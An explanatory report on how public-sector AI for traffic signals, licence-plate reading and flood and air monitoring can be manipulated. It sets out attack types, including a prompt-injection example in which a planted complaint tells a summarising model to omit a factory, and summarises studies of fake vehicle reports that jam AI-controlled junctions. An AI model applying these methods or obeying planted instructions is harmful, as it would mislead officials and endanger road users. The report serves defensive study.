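# Securing Government AI in Traffic Management, Public Safety and Environmental Monitoring Against Manipulation

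## How public agencies use AI on roads, in public safety and in environmental monitoring

Governments have long used automatic systems to monitor and manage public space. Traffic departments time signals, police forces check number plates against lists of wanted vehicles, and environment agencies forecast floods and smog from networks of gauges. Over roughly the past decade, many of these bodies have added machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from example data rather than from rules written by an engineer. In this setting, "AI" includes neural networks that find cars in video frames, optimisers that choose how long the next green light lasts, and models that predict tomorrow's river level from today's rainfall.

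Traffic management, public safety and environmental monitoring use AI for very different purposes, but their systems follow the same basic steps. A sensor, usually outdoors and unguarded, takes a measurement. Software turns the measurement into an estimate (six cars waiting on a side road, a particular license plate, a river flooding by midnight) and compares it with a rule, a list or a threshold. The result can change a traffic light, send out a patrol car or warn a town. Anyone who can alter the measurement, the estimate or the list can alter the resulting action. Manipulation means doing so deliberately, so that the output serves the person interfering. How much harm follows depends a lot on what checks there are between the software's output and the action.

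### How a signal controller chooses the next green

At a typical junction, a wire loop under the road senses the metal of a car above it, or a camera on a pole detects the car. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014), a study of a working signal network in Michigan, cites an older industry survey in which loops and video together made up 79% of US vehicle detection systems. The sensor sends its data to the controller, a small computer in a roadside metal cabinet, which switches the lights through relays.

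When a car arrives on a side street late at night, the loop registers it and the controller logs a "call" for that approach. Once the main road has had its minimum green, the controller ends that green, runs the yellow and a short all-red pause, and turns the side street green. Each further car over the loop extends the green slightly. The green ends when a long enough gap appears between cars or a preset maximum runs out.

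Fixed-time control is older and simpler than actuated control, which uses detectors to adjust the lights to traffic. Engineers set every interval in advance, and the lights repeat the same cycle whatever the traffic does. The US Federal Highway Administration's 2008 *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a later edition, lists it as an advantage that fixed-time signals need no detectors, so a detector fault cannot disturb them. For the same reason, a false reading cannot disturb them, but they also cannot respond to an unplanned surge. Semi-actuated control puts detectors only on the minor roads and keeps the main road green by default, while fully actuated control has detectors on every approach. Both use a maximum green time, which limits how long constant demand or a broken detector can keep an approach green. A detector loop that constantly reports a car still takes time from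 the other roads in every cycle, but only up to that limit.

Traffic-responsive plan selection falls between actuated and adaptive signal control. Engineers store a library of timing plans, and the system picks the one that best fits current detector readings. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) describes scoring each detector as $V + KO$, where $V$ is volume in vehicles per lane per hour, $O$ is occupancy, the percentage of time that a vehicle is on the detector, and $K$ is a constant. The score includes occupancy because a standing queue produces a low count, which would otherwise look like an empty road. With $K$ set at 17, a detector that is always occupied scores the same as a flow of 1,700 vehicles an hour. Agencies also smooth the readings over time and require a new plan to beat the current one by some margin before the signals switch plans. The manual therefore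 recommends the method for large changes in traffic that last half an hour or more. The smoothing keeps the signals from switching back and forth between plans, and it should also reduce the effect of a brief burst of bad data.

Adaptive control computes new timings as it runs instead of choosing them from a library. Some systems send revised settings to the controller and search only near the current ones: if an approach now gets 15 seconds, the software might consider 10 to 20 for the next round. Others plan over a rolling horizon. In the manual's example, a system compares hundreds of possible sequences for the next 60 seconds, acts on the first 5 seconds of the best one, then starts again. Minimum and maximum green times usually still apply. Adaptive control is more responsive but depends more on its sensors. It generally needs detection on every phase (each separately timed movement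 or group of movements). The manual warns agencies that the detectors must be highly reliable and that the system needs continuing attention after installation.

With reinforcement learning, nobody writes the timing rule or the search procedure. Instead, a program learns by running a simulated junction a very large number of times. At each step it receives the detector readings, keeps or changes the green, and gets a score $r$, typically the negative of the number of queued vehicles. Training adjusts the program to raise the discounted total $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so near-term queues count more than later ones. The result is usually a neural network that takes in readings and outputs the next phase. An engineer can test the network but cannot look up the threshold at which it switches, as she could with a plan library. Most published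 work on the method takes place in simulators.

Cities run a mixture of fixed and adaptive signals. In February 2026 Bangkok's administration counted 578 signalled junctions, of which 433 ran on fixed timing, 71 were adaptive with loop detectors and 74 were adaptive with cameras, according to The Thaiger's *Bangkok rolls out adaptive CCTV-AI traffic lights to tackle traffic*. Another 50 camera sites are due this year. The city credits the camera system with cutting travel time by 10% to 41%, a wide range that suggests the benefit depends heavily on the road. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes 19 junctions in Beijing's Haidian district where a large model uses roadside sensor data on flow and queues to generate about 200 candidate timing plans within 50 seconds. Its adjustments are modest, adding 1 to 15 seconds of green when a junction is congested.

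Officials and vendors use "AI traffic light" for all of these, and sometimes the main change is a camera in place of a loop detector. The effect of an error depends on which part of the system uses machine learning. If a neural network only counts cars and a conventional controller sets the signals, the existing limits on green time still apply when the count is wrong. If a learned model also chooses the phase, those limits apply only if someone has kept them in place.

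### The conflict monitor

A separate device at the junction checks the signals, whatever method selects the green. It is called a conflict monitor or a malfunction management unit, names that a test method from Washington State's transport department, WSDOT (2024), treats as synonyms. Ghena and colleagues describe it as a list of permitted light combinations stored as physical connections on a circuit board, so a change to the controller's program does not alter it. If two conflicting approaches get green together, the monitor overrides the controller and forces the junction into a known safe state such as flashing red. A yellow or red that is too short also triggers the monitor.

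*Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, part of the US federal manual on traffic control devices, requires agencies to give every signal an independent flasher and a monitor circuit that can start it. California's 2026 manual lets the monitor start flashing operation at any point in the signal cycle (Caltrans, 2026). When a malfunction triggers the flashing, Texas calls for red on every approach, according to TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*. The junction then keeps flashing until a technician has fixed the fault, according to *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic*, from Jefferson County, Colorado.

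A hardware monitor that works independently of the AI guards against the most frightening outcome, two streams of traffic sent into each other. The monitor only checks which lights are showing together, not whether they suit the traffic. It therefore does not detect a signal that holds an empty road on green for its full maximum or makes a bus route wait through every cycle, because these faults show only permitted combinations of lights. When the monitor trips, the junction's lights flash until somebody drives out to it, so even the safe state is a loss of service.

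### How a plate reader sends out a patrol

No circuit board stands between a police database and a traffic stop. What stands there is an officer, who may have a few seconds.

Plate readers, which police also call ANPR or ALPR, photograph passing cars and use software to read their number plates. The system stores each plate number with the time, the place and features such as the car's make, and compares it with a "hotlist" of stolen cars, vehicles linked to wanted people and missing-person cases. A match sends an alert to officers nearby. Good practice is for the officer to compare the photograph with the plate, then confirm with the agency that made the entry that it still stands, before stopping the car. An error in either the reading or the list can lead to a wrongful stop. Even when the reading is correct, police can stop an innocent driver, sometimes with weapons drawn, because the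 plate should already have been removed from the list.

The largest current example is probably Flock, an American company that says it has more than 120,000 cameras across the country, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*. Flock credits its system with helping in about a million police investigations last year. Officers can also search the stored readings later to see where a car has been. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, an internal investigation found that an officer had used the system more than 40 times to track a former partner, according to local reports cited by Axios. The readings were presumably accurate but the query was improper, so any account of who might abuse these systems should include insiders.

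Several other tools feed the same kind of decision:

- Face recognition converts a photograph of a face into a string of numbers and looks for close matches in a gallery. Detectives use it after the event on a still image, and London's Metropolitan Police also runs it live from vans in the street against a watchlist of wanted people.
- Gunshot detection places microphones on roofs and poles, works out where a bang came from by the differences in arrival time, and classifies it as gunfire or something else. With ShotSpotter, the best-known product, employees of the vendor review the sound before police receive an alert.
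- Weapon detection comes in two forms. One is software that scans camera footage for a visible gun; the other is a walk-through gate that senses metal and tries to tell a weapon from a laptop or a bunch of keys.
- Emergency-call triage transcribes a call as it happens and suggests how urgent it is or what questions to ask next. Some American call centres also let automated voice systems answer their non-emergency lines.

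These tools all produce claims about a person or an event that someone must act on quickly. The main safeguard is review before dispatch, and its value depends on whether the reviewer has evidence beyond what the software has shown.

### How a river model triggers a warning

Flood forecasting starts with upstream gauges that measure the height of the water and transmit it every few minutes. A model combines these readings with radar rainfall data and the weather forecast to estimate the water level at a town some hours later. If the estimate passes the height at which streets begin to flood, a duty forecaster decides whether to issue a warning. Once a warning is issued, phone calls go out, crews close barriers and the police shut roads. Machine learning is used mostly to estimate the water level, with a model trained on past rain and river records replacing equations for how water moves through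 soil and channels. Google's Flood Hub publishes forecasts of this kind for rivers in scores of countries, many of which have few gauges.

Agencies manage air quality in a similar way. Monitoring stations measure fine particles and gases, and a model estimates air quality between the stations and forecasts it for the next day. A forecast above a certain limit leads to a health alert or, in some cities, to restrictions on traffic and factories. Regulators also average the readings over months or years to determine whether an area meets its legal standard, so one station's readings can affect every business in the district.

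Satellite detection software scans images from orbit for fires, cleared forest, oil slicks or methane plumes, and passes the location to people who can check it. The UN Environment Programme runs such a service for methane and notifies the governments and companies concerned. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. They produce a forecast in minutes, with far less computing power than a physics simulation needs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into regular operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. Both models start from the same observations, so the AI model also depends on accurate instruments.

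### Agencies, vendors and the people they measure

Redland City Council's *Smart traffic monitoring* is a notice about a trial in Queensland of sensors that count cyclists and pedestrians. It names the council as accountable for the trial and the use of the data, and a company, Vivacity Labs, as the technology provider. Many arrangements appear to divide responsibility this simply but are less clear in practice.

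In signal timing, for example, Miovision (2026), a Canadian vendor, says that agencies typically retime a signal every three to five years, at $3,000 to $5,000 per junction. Those are a seller's figures, but the burden is real and explains why agencies want automation. The company's new cloud platform has a chat-style assistant that identifies poorly performing junctions, a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates) that generates new plans, and a module that sends the approved plan to controllers on the street. An engineer reviews the plan before it goes out, so the agency still makes the decision, but the connection between the software account and the roadside cabinet depends on equipment that somebody else operates.

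Vendors of license plate readers can set something close to policy. Flock has announced that it is making misuse detection mandatory for all customers and cutting its default storage period to a week, from 30 days in some places. Few police chiefs could change practice so widely or so quickly. Cities can still leave. Denver cut off Flock in February 2026 and now contracts with a competitor, Axon, under new rules on retention and on sharing data with federal authorities.

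Often a firm or department also acts as integrator, joining cameras, controllers, networks and databases from different makers into one system. Responsibility gets hard to trace where these parts connect. Georgia's transport department is testing AI on its statewide cameras to spot crashes, stalled vehicles and wrong-way drivers (gHale, *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection*, 2026). Yatis Dodia, a Georgia Tech engineer helping to secure the network, points out that it includes components connected from city and county systems as well as the state's own. Dubai also plans to connect every signal in the emirate to one management centre early next year, according to Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026).

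Members of the public do not sign the contracts for these systems and cannot opt out individually, as they could by deleting an app. A driver cannot decline the camera at a junction, and a resident cannot choose a different river gauge. People who object have to do so collectively. Axios reports that DeFlock, a campaign against the cameras, has counted 23 cases since July of governments ending or rejecting contracts or switching cameras off. Some opponents have sabotaged the cameras instead.

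### Why these services attract manipulation

People have much more to gain from fooling the systems described above than from fooling a photo-sorting app, because the results affect them. A haulier would benefit from a longer green light on his route, the driver of a stolen car from a misread plate, and a factory next to an air monitor from clean readings on the days that count. Mirjalili (2026) notes in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* that software that allocates green time has to rank a full bus, a queue of cars and children waiting to cross. Once an agency has settled that ranking, anyone who can look like the favoured group benefits.

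The public can also easily reach the loops, cameras and gauges, because they have to be placed where the traffic and the water are. The systems' output is an action with physical or legal force, which is hard to reverse. An agency can't undo a night in a cell or an evacuation the way it can correct a database entry.

Vandalism is in one respect easier to deal with than manipulation, because somebody notices when a smashed camera stops sending pictures, while a manipulated sensor keeps sending readings that may look plausible. According to gHale, the Georgia project began by gathering examples of data from the state's networks, and its researchers are evaluating machine learning as a way to detect irregularities in such data that may indicate a cyber threat.

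## What counts as manipulation

Manipulation of a public AI system is a deliberate act that changes what the system perceives, learns or stores so that its output serves the person who did it. Most disputes about whether an act counts are about whether it was deliberate, whether it really changed the system's inputs, learning or stored data, or whose purpose the output served.

The usual vocabulary for the techniques comes from NIST, the US standards institute. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of its taxonomy, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is a voluntary reference that covers attacks exploiting the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. Public agencies need a wider list, because much of what can go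 wrong at a roadside cabinet doesn't involve machine learning. They have to add false data injection and device takeover to NIST's categories, which include evasion, poisoning and prompt injection.

### Five kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model misreads it, without changing the model itself. Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Evasion also happens outside research. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ID.me, a company that checks identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to try to claim unemployment benefits. The figure counts all attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

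Poisoning means corrupting the data or components from which developers build or update a model. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mistrain its spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. The filter was vulnerable because it kept learning from incoming mail. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent operating data, because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor during that period can get the detector to treat the corruption as normal. River gauges and traffic detectors drift too, so any agency that retrains on its own feed is vulnerable to the same attack.

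Poisoning can also come through a supplier. A backdoored model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Wenger and colleagues showed that sunglasses could serve as a trigger in face recognition.

False data injection means sending fabricated measurements or reports through a channel that the system trusts. For example, some junctions accept vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) messages, in which vehicles report their position and speed by radio to roadside equipment. An attacker could inject false data by transmitting messages for a car that does not exist. A better model would not help, because the software already reads the messages correctly.

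Prompt injection works on language models and on models that read both text and images. These models receive instructions and data in a single stream, so text in the data can act as an instruction. For example, if a city uses a language model to summarise residents' complaints about pollution, someone could submit a complaint containing an instruction to leave out anything about a particular plant. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have shown planted text can make a system produce false summaries or hide sources. They call this indirect prompt injection, because a third party plants the text and the model's user, here the official who reads the summary, is often the victim.

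Device takeover means gaining control of a controller, camera or server and changing its settings, records or commands. In 2025, pranksters did this to American crosswalk buttons, making them play fake celebrity voices, and no AI was involved. Takeover matters to AI systems because someone who controls the device behind a model does not need to fool the model. It can also enable the other attacks, since an intruder on a server can edit a hotlist or the next batch of training data.

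### Error, failure and misuse

A worn detector loop that reports a car all night sends the same signal as one that somebody has tampered with. A technician often can't tell a fault from manipulation using the data alone, and may have to open the cabinet to find out.

The distinction between faults and manipulation still matters because an attacker can choose when sensors fail. Suppose three gauges measure the same river and the software takes the majority reading. If each gauge fails independently 1% of the time, two or more are wrong together about 0.03% of the time ($3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3$). An attacker who can reach two of the gauges can make them wrong together at any time, so the calculation that justified the third gauge, which assumed independent failures, no longer holds.

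Honest error is a wrong output that nobody tried to cause, as when a face matcher confuses two similar men. Agencies measure it as an average over ordinary cases. An attacker searches for the worst case, so a plate reader with high average accuracy can still fail every time on a plate the attacker has prepared. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their taxonomy because it needs no adversary.

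Misuse by an authorised user is a separate case, in which the output is correct but the purpose is wrong, as with the Ohio officer who tracked a former partner. Making the model harder to fool would not have helped the victim, but reviewing access logs and disciplining offenders might have. The term needs care in contracts because NIST uses "misuse" to mean getting around a developer's restrictions on a generative model.

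### Knowledge, access, budget and goal

A claim that a system "resists manipulation" means little until somebody states who is trying. A threat model does that in four parts.

*Knowledge* is what the attacker understands about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and watch the results. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and attackers can also build a substitute model, design the attack on it, and then use that attack against the real system. Many attackers use simpler methods. When Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial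 examples, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

*Access* is what the attacker can reach: the live input (exposed to almost anyone when the sensors are outdoors), the training data, its labels, the source code, the model, or documents the model will later process.

An attacker's *budget* is the money, equipment and time they can commit and the risk of arrest they can accept. NIST's taxonomy has no separate heading for it. For a public agency, budget probably matters more than the attacker's knowledge, since the likely attackers are not research laboratories.

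*Goal* is the result the attacker wants. NIST divides attackers' goals against predictive models into integrity (causing a wrong output that suits the attacker), availability (making the service unreliable for others) and privacy (leaking protected information). A haulier who wants one green light needs to manipulate a signal for a few seconds at one junction, while a saboteur who wants gridlock needs to manipulate signals at many junctions at once.

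A factory manager might want low readings from the air monitor next door. He knows where the station is and which days count, but nothing about the forecasting model. He can reach the air inlet of one station but not the network. He can spare an employee for an afternoon and wants to avoid prison. A fence and a second station might protect the readings from him, but encrypting the model's parameters would not.

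### The feasible set

Researchers write the attacker's problem in one line. Let $x$ be the honest input, $f$ the system that turns inputs into outputs, and $G$ the set of outputs that serve the attacker's goal. He looks for a change $d$ such that

$$f(x + d) \in G, \qquad d \in C.$$

The feasible set $C$ contains all the changes the attacker can make. In the threat model, his knowledge is how well he can predict $f$, his access and budget determine $C$, and his goal determines $G$. In poisoning, he instead changes the training data $D$ and wants the model trained on $D + d$ to give an output in $G$ later.

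The factory example shows how much depends on $C$. Suppose the agency estimates fine particles in the district as $f = 0.7a + 0.3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the readings at two stations, and issues an alert when $f$ reaches 40. If $a = 50$ and $b = 40$, then $f = 47$ and the agency issues an alert. If the manager could lower both readings by 8, $f$ would fall to 39 and there would be no alert. But he can reach only the second station, so he would have to push $b$ below about 16.7 to prevent the alert. If the agency then rejects any pair of readings more than 20 apart, the lowest $b$ it accepts is 30, which gives $f = 44$ and still triggers the alert. This rule leaves the model's weights unchanged but removes from $C$ every change that would have prevented the alert.

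Much of the research on images defines $C$ differently, as the set of changes that alter no pixel's value by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, or $C = \{d : \|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$. The limit is meant to keep a person looking at the picture from noticing the change. A standard white-box attack repeatedly takes a small step along the model's gradient towards the wrong answer, bringing the change back inside $C$ whenever it falls outside.

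For public sensors, this set wrongly includes changes that nobody could make, because a person at the roadside can't edit single pixels inside a camera. It also wrongly leaves out large, crude changes that are easy to make and that no human is watching for, such as tape over a number plate.

The proper limit on $C$ is realisability, the requirement that the attacker can carry out the change physically or over a real channel. Stickers on a sign have to work from different distances and angles, in changing light and through an imperfect camera, so designers of such attacks optimise $d$ over a range of simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation. Pierazzi and colleagues, who studied Android malware, distinguish the numbers a model uses from the real object behind them, and point out that a change to the numbers may match no object that could exist. In traffic sensor data,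 for example, a queue of 7.4 cars is impossible, and so is a car at the stop line that passed no upstream detector, if every route has one.

An attack that succeeds only on the numbers is still a warning about $f$. It is weak evidence about the street.

### Hard cases

In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert showed a video of himself pulling a handcart of 99 second-hand phones along streets with almost no cars. Google Maps, which estimates congestion from its users' phones, marked the streets red. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports that every phone had its own SIM card and was navigating. SoS-VO's *An Artist Used 99 Phones to Fake a Google Maps Traffic Jam* traces the idea to a May Day demonstration where Maps had reported a jam on a road without cars because it was picking up the demonstrators' phones.

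The crowd and the cart sent Google much the same data. Under the definition, they differ only in intention, so the cart counts as manipulation and the crowd's data as an honest error.

The trick also had clear limits. Weckert could add reports but could not delete those from real drivers. The trick worked only while the cart was moving, and the jam vanished when another vehicle using Maps drove past, according to Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps*. It needed only modest resources, and somebody later repeated the effect with as few as 20 phones, Android Authority reports.

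Weckert's work counts as manipulation because the output served his purpose, and the definition does not require malice or profit. People can still reasonably resist the word. He made no money, and he said in Vice's *This Man Created Traffic Jams on Google Maps Using a Red Wagon* that he wanted people to think about the space cities give to cars. The Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks* page lists a Social Impact Award for the work. But Weckert also acknowledged that sending drivers down other streets could cause a real jam elsewhere. An authorised security test is manipulation in the same sense, though people generally accept it.

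The type of attack is less clear. Each phone reported its true position and speed, but the inference that 99 phones meant 99 vehicles was false. That looks more like evasion than false data injection, though it would count as injection if each account is treated as a claim to be a separate driver. Either way, checking that each message came from a genuine phone would not have caught it. According to 9to5Google, Google replied that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but could not yet identify wagons.

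Wearing a mask for privacy and taping over a number plate are both evasion under the definition, because each deliberately changes what a camera records and benefits the person when the system finds no match. A mask worn against the cold or a plate covered in farm mud does not count, because nobody intended to affect a camera. The two deliberate acts differ in a duty that the definition does not cover. Drivers generally have to show a readable plate, while pedestrians in most places do not have to show a readable face.

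Some would exclude withholding information from the definition, on the grounds that a system with nothing to read has not been misled. This is partly right, depending on how the system handles the missing information. A camera that logs "vehicle, plate unreadable" has produced a correct output, but one that logs nothing has let the driver through as though his plate were clean. A mask that resembles another person's face would still count as manipulation under the narrower definition, because it supplies a false answer.

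An official who blocks an air sensor, as officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an did, may be authorized to enter the station. The act is still manipulation by an insider, rather than misuse, because the official made the reading wrong. False data injection is the nearest label, since the tampered reading enters through a trusted channel. If the agency later trains a forecasting model on the same records, the act is also poisoning. Opinions will differ more over an official who has the street beside the monitor washed every morning. The sensor then accurately measures the air that reaches it, and only the inference from that spot to the rest of the district is false. This case resembles Weckert's cart, and intention should decide it in the same way, although it is hard to prove why a city washed a street.

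A false emergency call can be manipulation even if the software makes no error. The caller describes a shooting that never happened, and the triage tool correctly transcribes the words and ranks the call as urgent. The call meets the definition because it alters "what a system perceives". The caller has put a fabricated report into a trusted channel, which is false data injection. A sceptic could object that the hoax would have fooled a human operator just as well, and that calling it an attack on AI inflates the category. NIST's scope supports this objection, since the caller exploits nothing statistical. For the agency, the label matters less than the remedy, which is confirmation from a second source. If the caller had instead learned which phrases raise the model's urgency score and used them to get a minor complaint answered sooner, the attack would be evasion, which exploits a weakness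 in the model itself.

### Why flawless software can still be manipulated

None of these cases depended on a bug. In ordinary software, a flaw makes the code do something its author didn't intend, and a patch fixes it. A trained model can run exactly as written and still give a bad answer, because it learned its behaviour from examples that didn't cover the attacker's input, so there is no faulty line to correct. Retraining on such attacks helps somewhat, usually with some loss of accuracy on normal inputs.

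Defences against adversarial inputs have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen published defences, by tailoring each attack to the defence. Vassilev and colleagues add that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes provide. Even a perfect model could be misled by fabricated readings.

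Firewalls and passwords still matter. Vassilev and colleagues say that securing AI means combining the specialised defences with established practice for secure software. Much of that practice shrinks $C$. Authenticated messages stop outsiders from reporting vehicles that don't exist, access controls keep them out of the training data, and published checksums let an agency confirm that the dataset it downloaded is the one the provider released. Protecting the model file also limits the attacker's knowledge, because an attacker who steals it can calculate attacks from the model's internals (white-box) instead of guessing from outside (black-box).

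Someone who can write directly to a signal controller can choose any setting the hardware permits. The robustness of the vehicle-counting model is then irrelevant, and the conflict monitor is one of the few remaining limits.

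## False traffic data and AI signal control

The first public security study of a working signal network dealt with break-ins and involved no AI. Ghena and colleagues examined a Michigan network of just under a hundred signals with the road agency's cooperation. The radio links between junctions had no encryption, the devices still used their default passwords, and the controllers had a known security flaw. All the junctions shared one network, so an intruder who got in at any point could send commands to any of them. The team changed the lights on command at one real junction, though MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan’s Traffic Lights* (2014) put the number of hacked lights at nearly 100, which is the size of the whole network.

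These were ordinary security failures with standard remedies, such as encryption, new passwords and software updates. The Federal Highway Administration's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) alerted state transport departments to the findings and repeated known ways of protecting the link between traffic centres and street equipment. The controller's manufacturer, however, told the researchers that it had followed the industry standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security".

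Ghena and colleagues also mention an attack that did not require access to the controller. Earlier in 2014, Cesar Cerrudo of the security firm IOActive showed that he could impersonate a wireless vehicle detector buried in the road and change the timing of the lights with false readings. New passwords on the controller would not have stopped him, because the controller was working as its makers intended.

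### One false car in a connected-vehicle system

Connected vehicles send V2I messages, which let a signal controller plan for cars that have not yet reached a detector. The US Department of Transportation sponsored one such system, I-SIG. Its roadside computer estimates when each approaching car will reach the stop line, then looks for the order and length of green lights that minimize total delay. In road tests in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, I-SIG cut total delay by 26.6%.

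In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) assumed that agencies had already fixed the weaknesses found in Michigan, that every vehicle signed its messages with a valid certificate, and that the system checked the signatures correctly. Their attacker has one car with its real certificate and falsifies only the position and speed it reports. She can do this while parked at a petrol station beside the junction. Chen and colleagues compare tampering with the car's radio unit to jailbreaking a phone, which owners often do.

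The researchers ran the attack only in simulation, for ethical reasons. They generated 873 snapshots of traffic at a typical American junction and, for each one, tried every false arrival time and direction that the system would accept, about a thousand options. The worst option raised total delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, by 68.1% on average. If delay without I-SIG is 100, I-SIG brings it down to 73.4 and the false car raises it to 123.4 (73.4 × 1.681), which is worse than having no connected-vehicle system. A faster search that an ordinary laptop could finish in a few seconds raised delay by 68.0%.

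A single false car could have a large effect on I-SIG, even though the system minimises the delay of more than a hundred vehicles, because its developers had limited how far ahead it planned. The roadside computer had to finish each plan within the minimum green, usually 5 to 7 seconds, and planning three stages ahead took it more than 3 seconds. The developers therefore had it plan only two stages ahead, which gave each direction one turn. The algorithm had to fit every car it knew of into that turn, so a car due very late kept the light green while the other directions waited. Without false data, planning two stages ahead added only 6.5% to total delay compared with planning five, which is probably why nobody worried about it. With five stages, the algorithm could leave the late car for its next turn, and the effect of the attack fell to 11.5%.

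I-SIG had another weakness, which faster computers would not fix. Until nearly all cars have the radio, the system has to guess where the others are. It finds the farthest stopped car that has sent a message and assumes a queue fills the lane from there to the stop line, with one car every 6.56 metres. A false report of one car standing 300 metres back can therefore make the system estimate a queue of about 45 cars.

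Chen and colleagues tested this on a map of a real junction, using an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted, with a false report at every planning step. With half the cars equipped and five-stage planning, total delay rose by 193.3%. Cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked the cars going straight on. In one run, 22% of the cars that arrived during the jam needed more than 7 minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute. Two-stage planning did better, with a 64.2% rise under the attack suited to it, because five-stage planning can postpone the same cars repeatedly. The US government estimated at the time that it would take 25 to 30 years for 95% of cars to have the radio, so agencies would have to manage a mix of equipped and unequipped cars for decades.

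In 2021 Huang, Feng and colleagues attacked I-SIG without the earlier assumption that the attacker knows its control logic. They trained a model to imitate I-SIG, used it to plan the false data, and still increased delay significantly. Other researchers attacked signal controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but they generally assumed the attacker had something few people have, such as the neural network's weights, a view of all the traffic or a group of colluding cars.

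### A learned controller at a junction in Cologne

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, October 2026 preprint) tests an attacker with much less information against a signal controller that uses deep reinforcement learning (DRL). The simulation covers one junction in Cologne, with its real layout and a traffic level calibrated to the site. Every 10 seconds, a neural network receives the queue length and the first car's waiting time for each of eight lanes, then picks one of eight signal phases. These figures come from vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) reports, which no loop or camera checks. With honest reports, the mean wait was 5.3 seconds, against 38.9 seconds under fixed timing.

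The attacker is on one approach to the junction. She knows the traffic there and the current phase of the lights, but not the inner workings of the network that controls them. She can overstate the queue on her own two lanes, but she can't erase real cars or alter the reports from the other approaches. She first records how the lights respond to the traffic on her approach and trains a stand-in network to predict them. Because the stand-in covers only one of the four approaches, it matches the real controller's choice 79% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the full reports. She then uses it to decide how many fake cars to report at each step.

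With up to ten fake cars per lane, the mean wait across the junction rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds. With up to twenty, it rose to 27.2 seconds, which is still shorter than the wait under fixed-time signals, so an agency that switched the AI off and returned to fixed timing would not have reduced the wait. An attacker who could see every approach did about as well (16.7 and 26.7 seconds), so restricting the attacker's view gave almost no protection.

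Other drivers bore nearly all of the added delay. At ten cars per lane, the wait on the other approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. Her approach got 66% of the green time instead of 46%. The lights also changed less often, so the delay came from the long greens on her road and not from time lost in switching.

She gained only half a second, too little to justify the effort for a haulier. The gain might be larger at a junction where her wait was longer. Someone who wanted to jam the junction would get far more from the same effort.

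The headline figures come from one of the more susceptible controllers. Saleh and colleagues trained five others in the same way from different random starts, and at ten cars per lane their mean wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. All five got worse, but by less than the one behind the headline figures. The wait also rose when simulated traffic was a fifth lighter (from 2.9 to 10.8 seconds) or a fifth heavier (from 8.3 to 17.4 seconds). Saleh and colleagues simulated only one junction, did not test a defence, and measured added delay but not collisions.

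### Why a crude attack does as well as an informed one

Saleh and colleagues also compared attackers who knew different amounts about the controller.

| Attacker | Mean wait, up to 10 invented cars per lane | Mean wait, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Invents a random number of cars | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Uses a stand-in trained on her own approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always reports the largest feasible queue | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
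| Uses the controller's own gradients, same limits | 17.0 s | – |
| Uses the gradients and may alter any reported number | 56.4 s | – |

The two gradient rows come from a separate set of ten runs, in which the stand-in attacker scored 16.4 seconds. Differences of a second or two between the middle rows mean little.

The attacker who always reports the largest queue knows nothing about the controller, yet she does as much damage as one who can read its internals. The reason lies in the feasible set $C$, the changes an attacker is able to make. Here it is

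$$C = \{(d_1, d_2) : 0 \le d_1 \le 10,\; 0 \le d_2 \le 10\},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the cars she adds to her two lanes. Take a simple controller that gives the next green to the approach with the most reported cars. Three real cars are waiting on her approach and eight on the busiest of the others, so she needs to invent at least six. An attacker who has the controller's code can work this out and report exactly six. One who has no idea reports the maximum and also gets the green.

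If a longer reported queue never makes a controller less likely to serve that approach, the largest report is always at least as good for the attacker as any smaller one, so her best point in $C$ is always the same corner. Gradients add nothing because they show which way to change an input, and she can only increase it. A random report does worse because it is sometimes too small. A neural network need not follow this rule exactly, but the results look like those of a network that nearly does.

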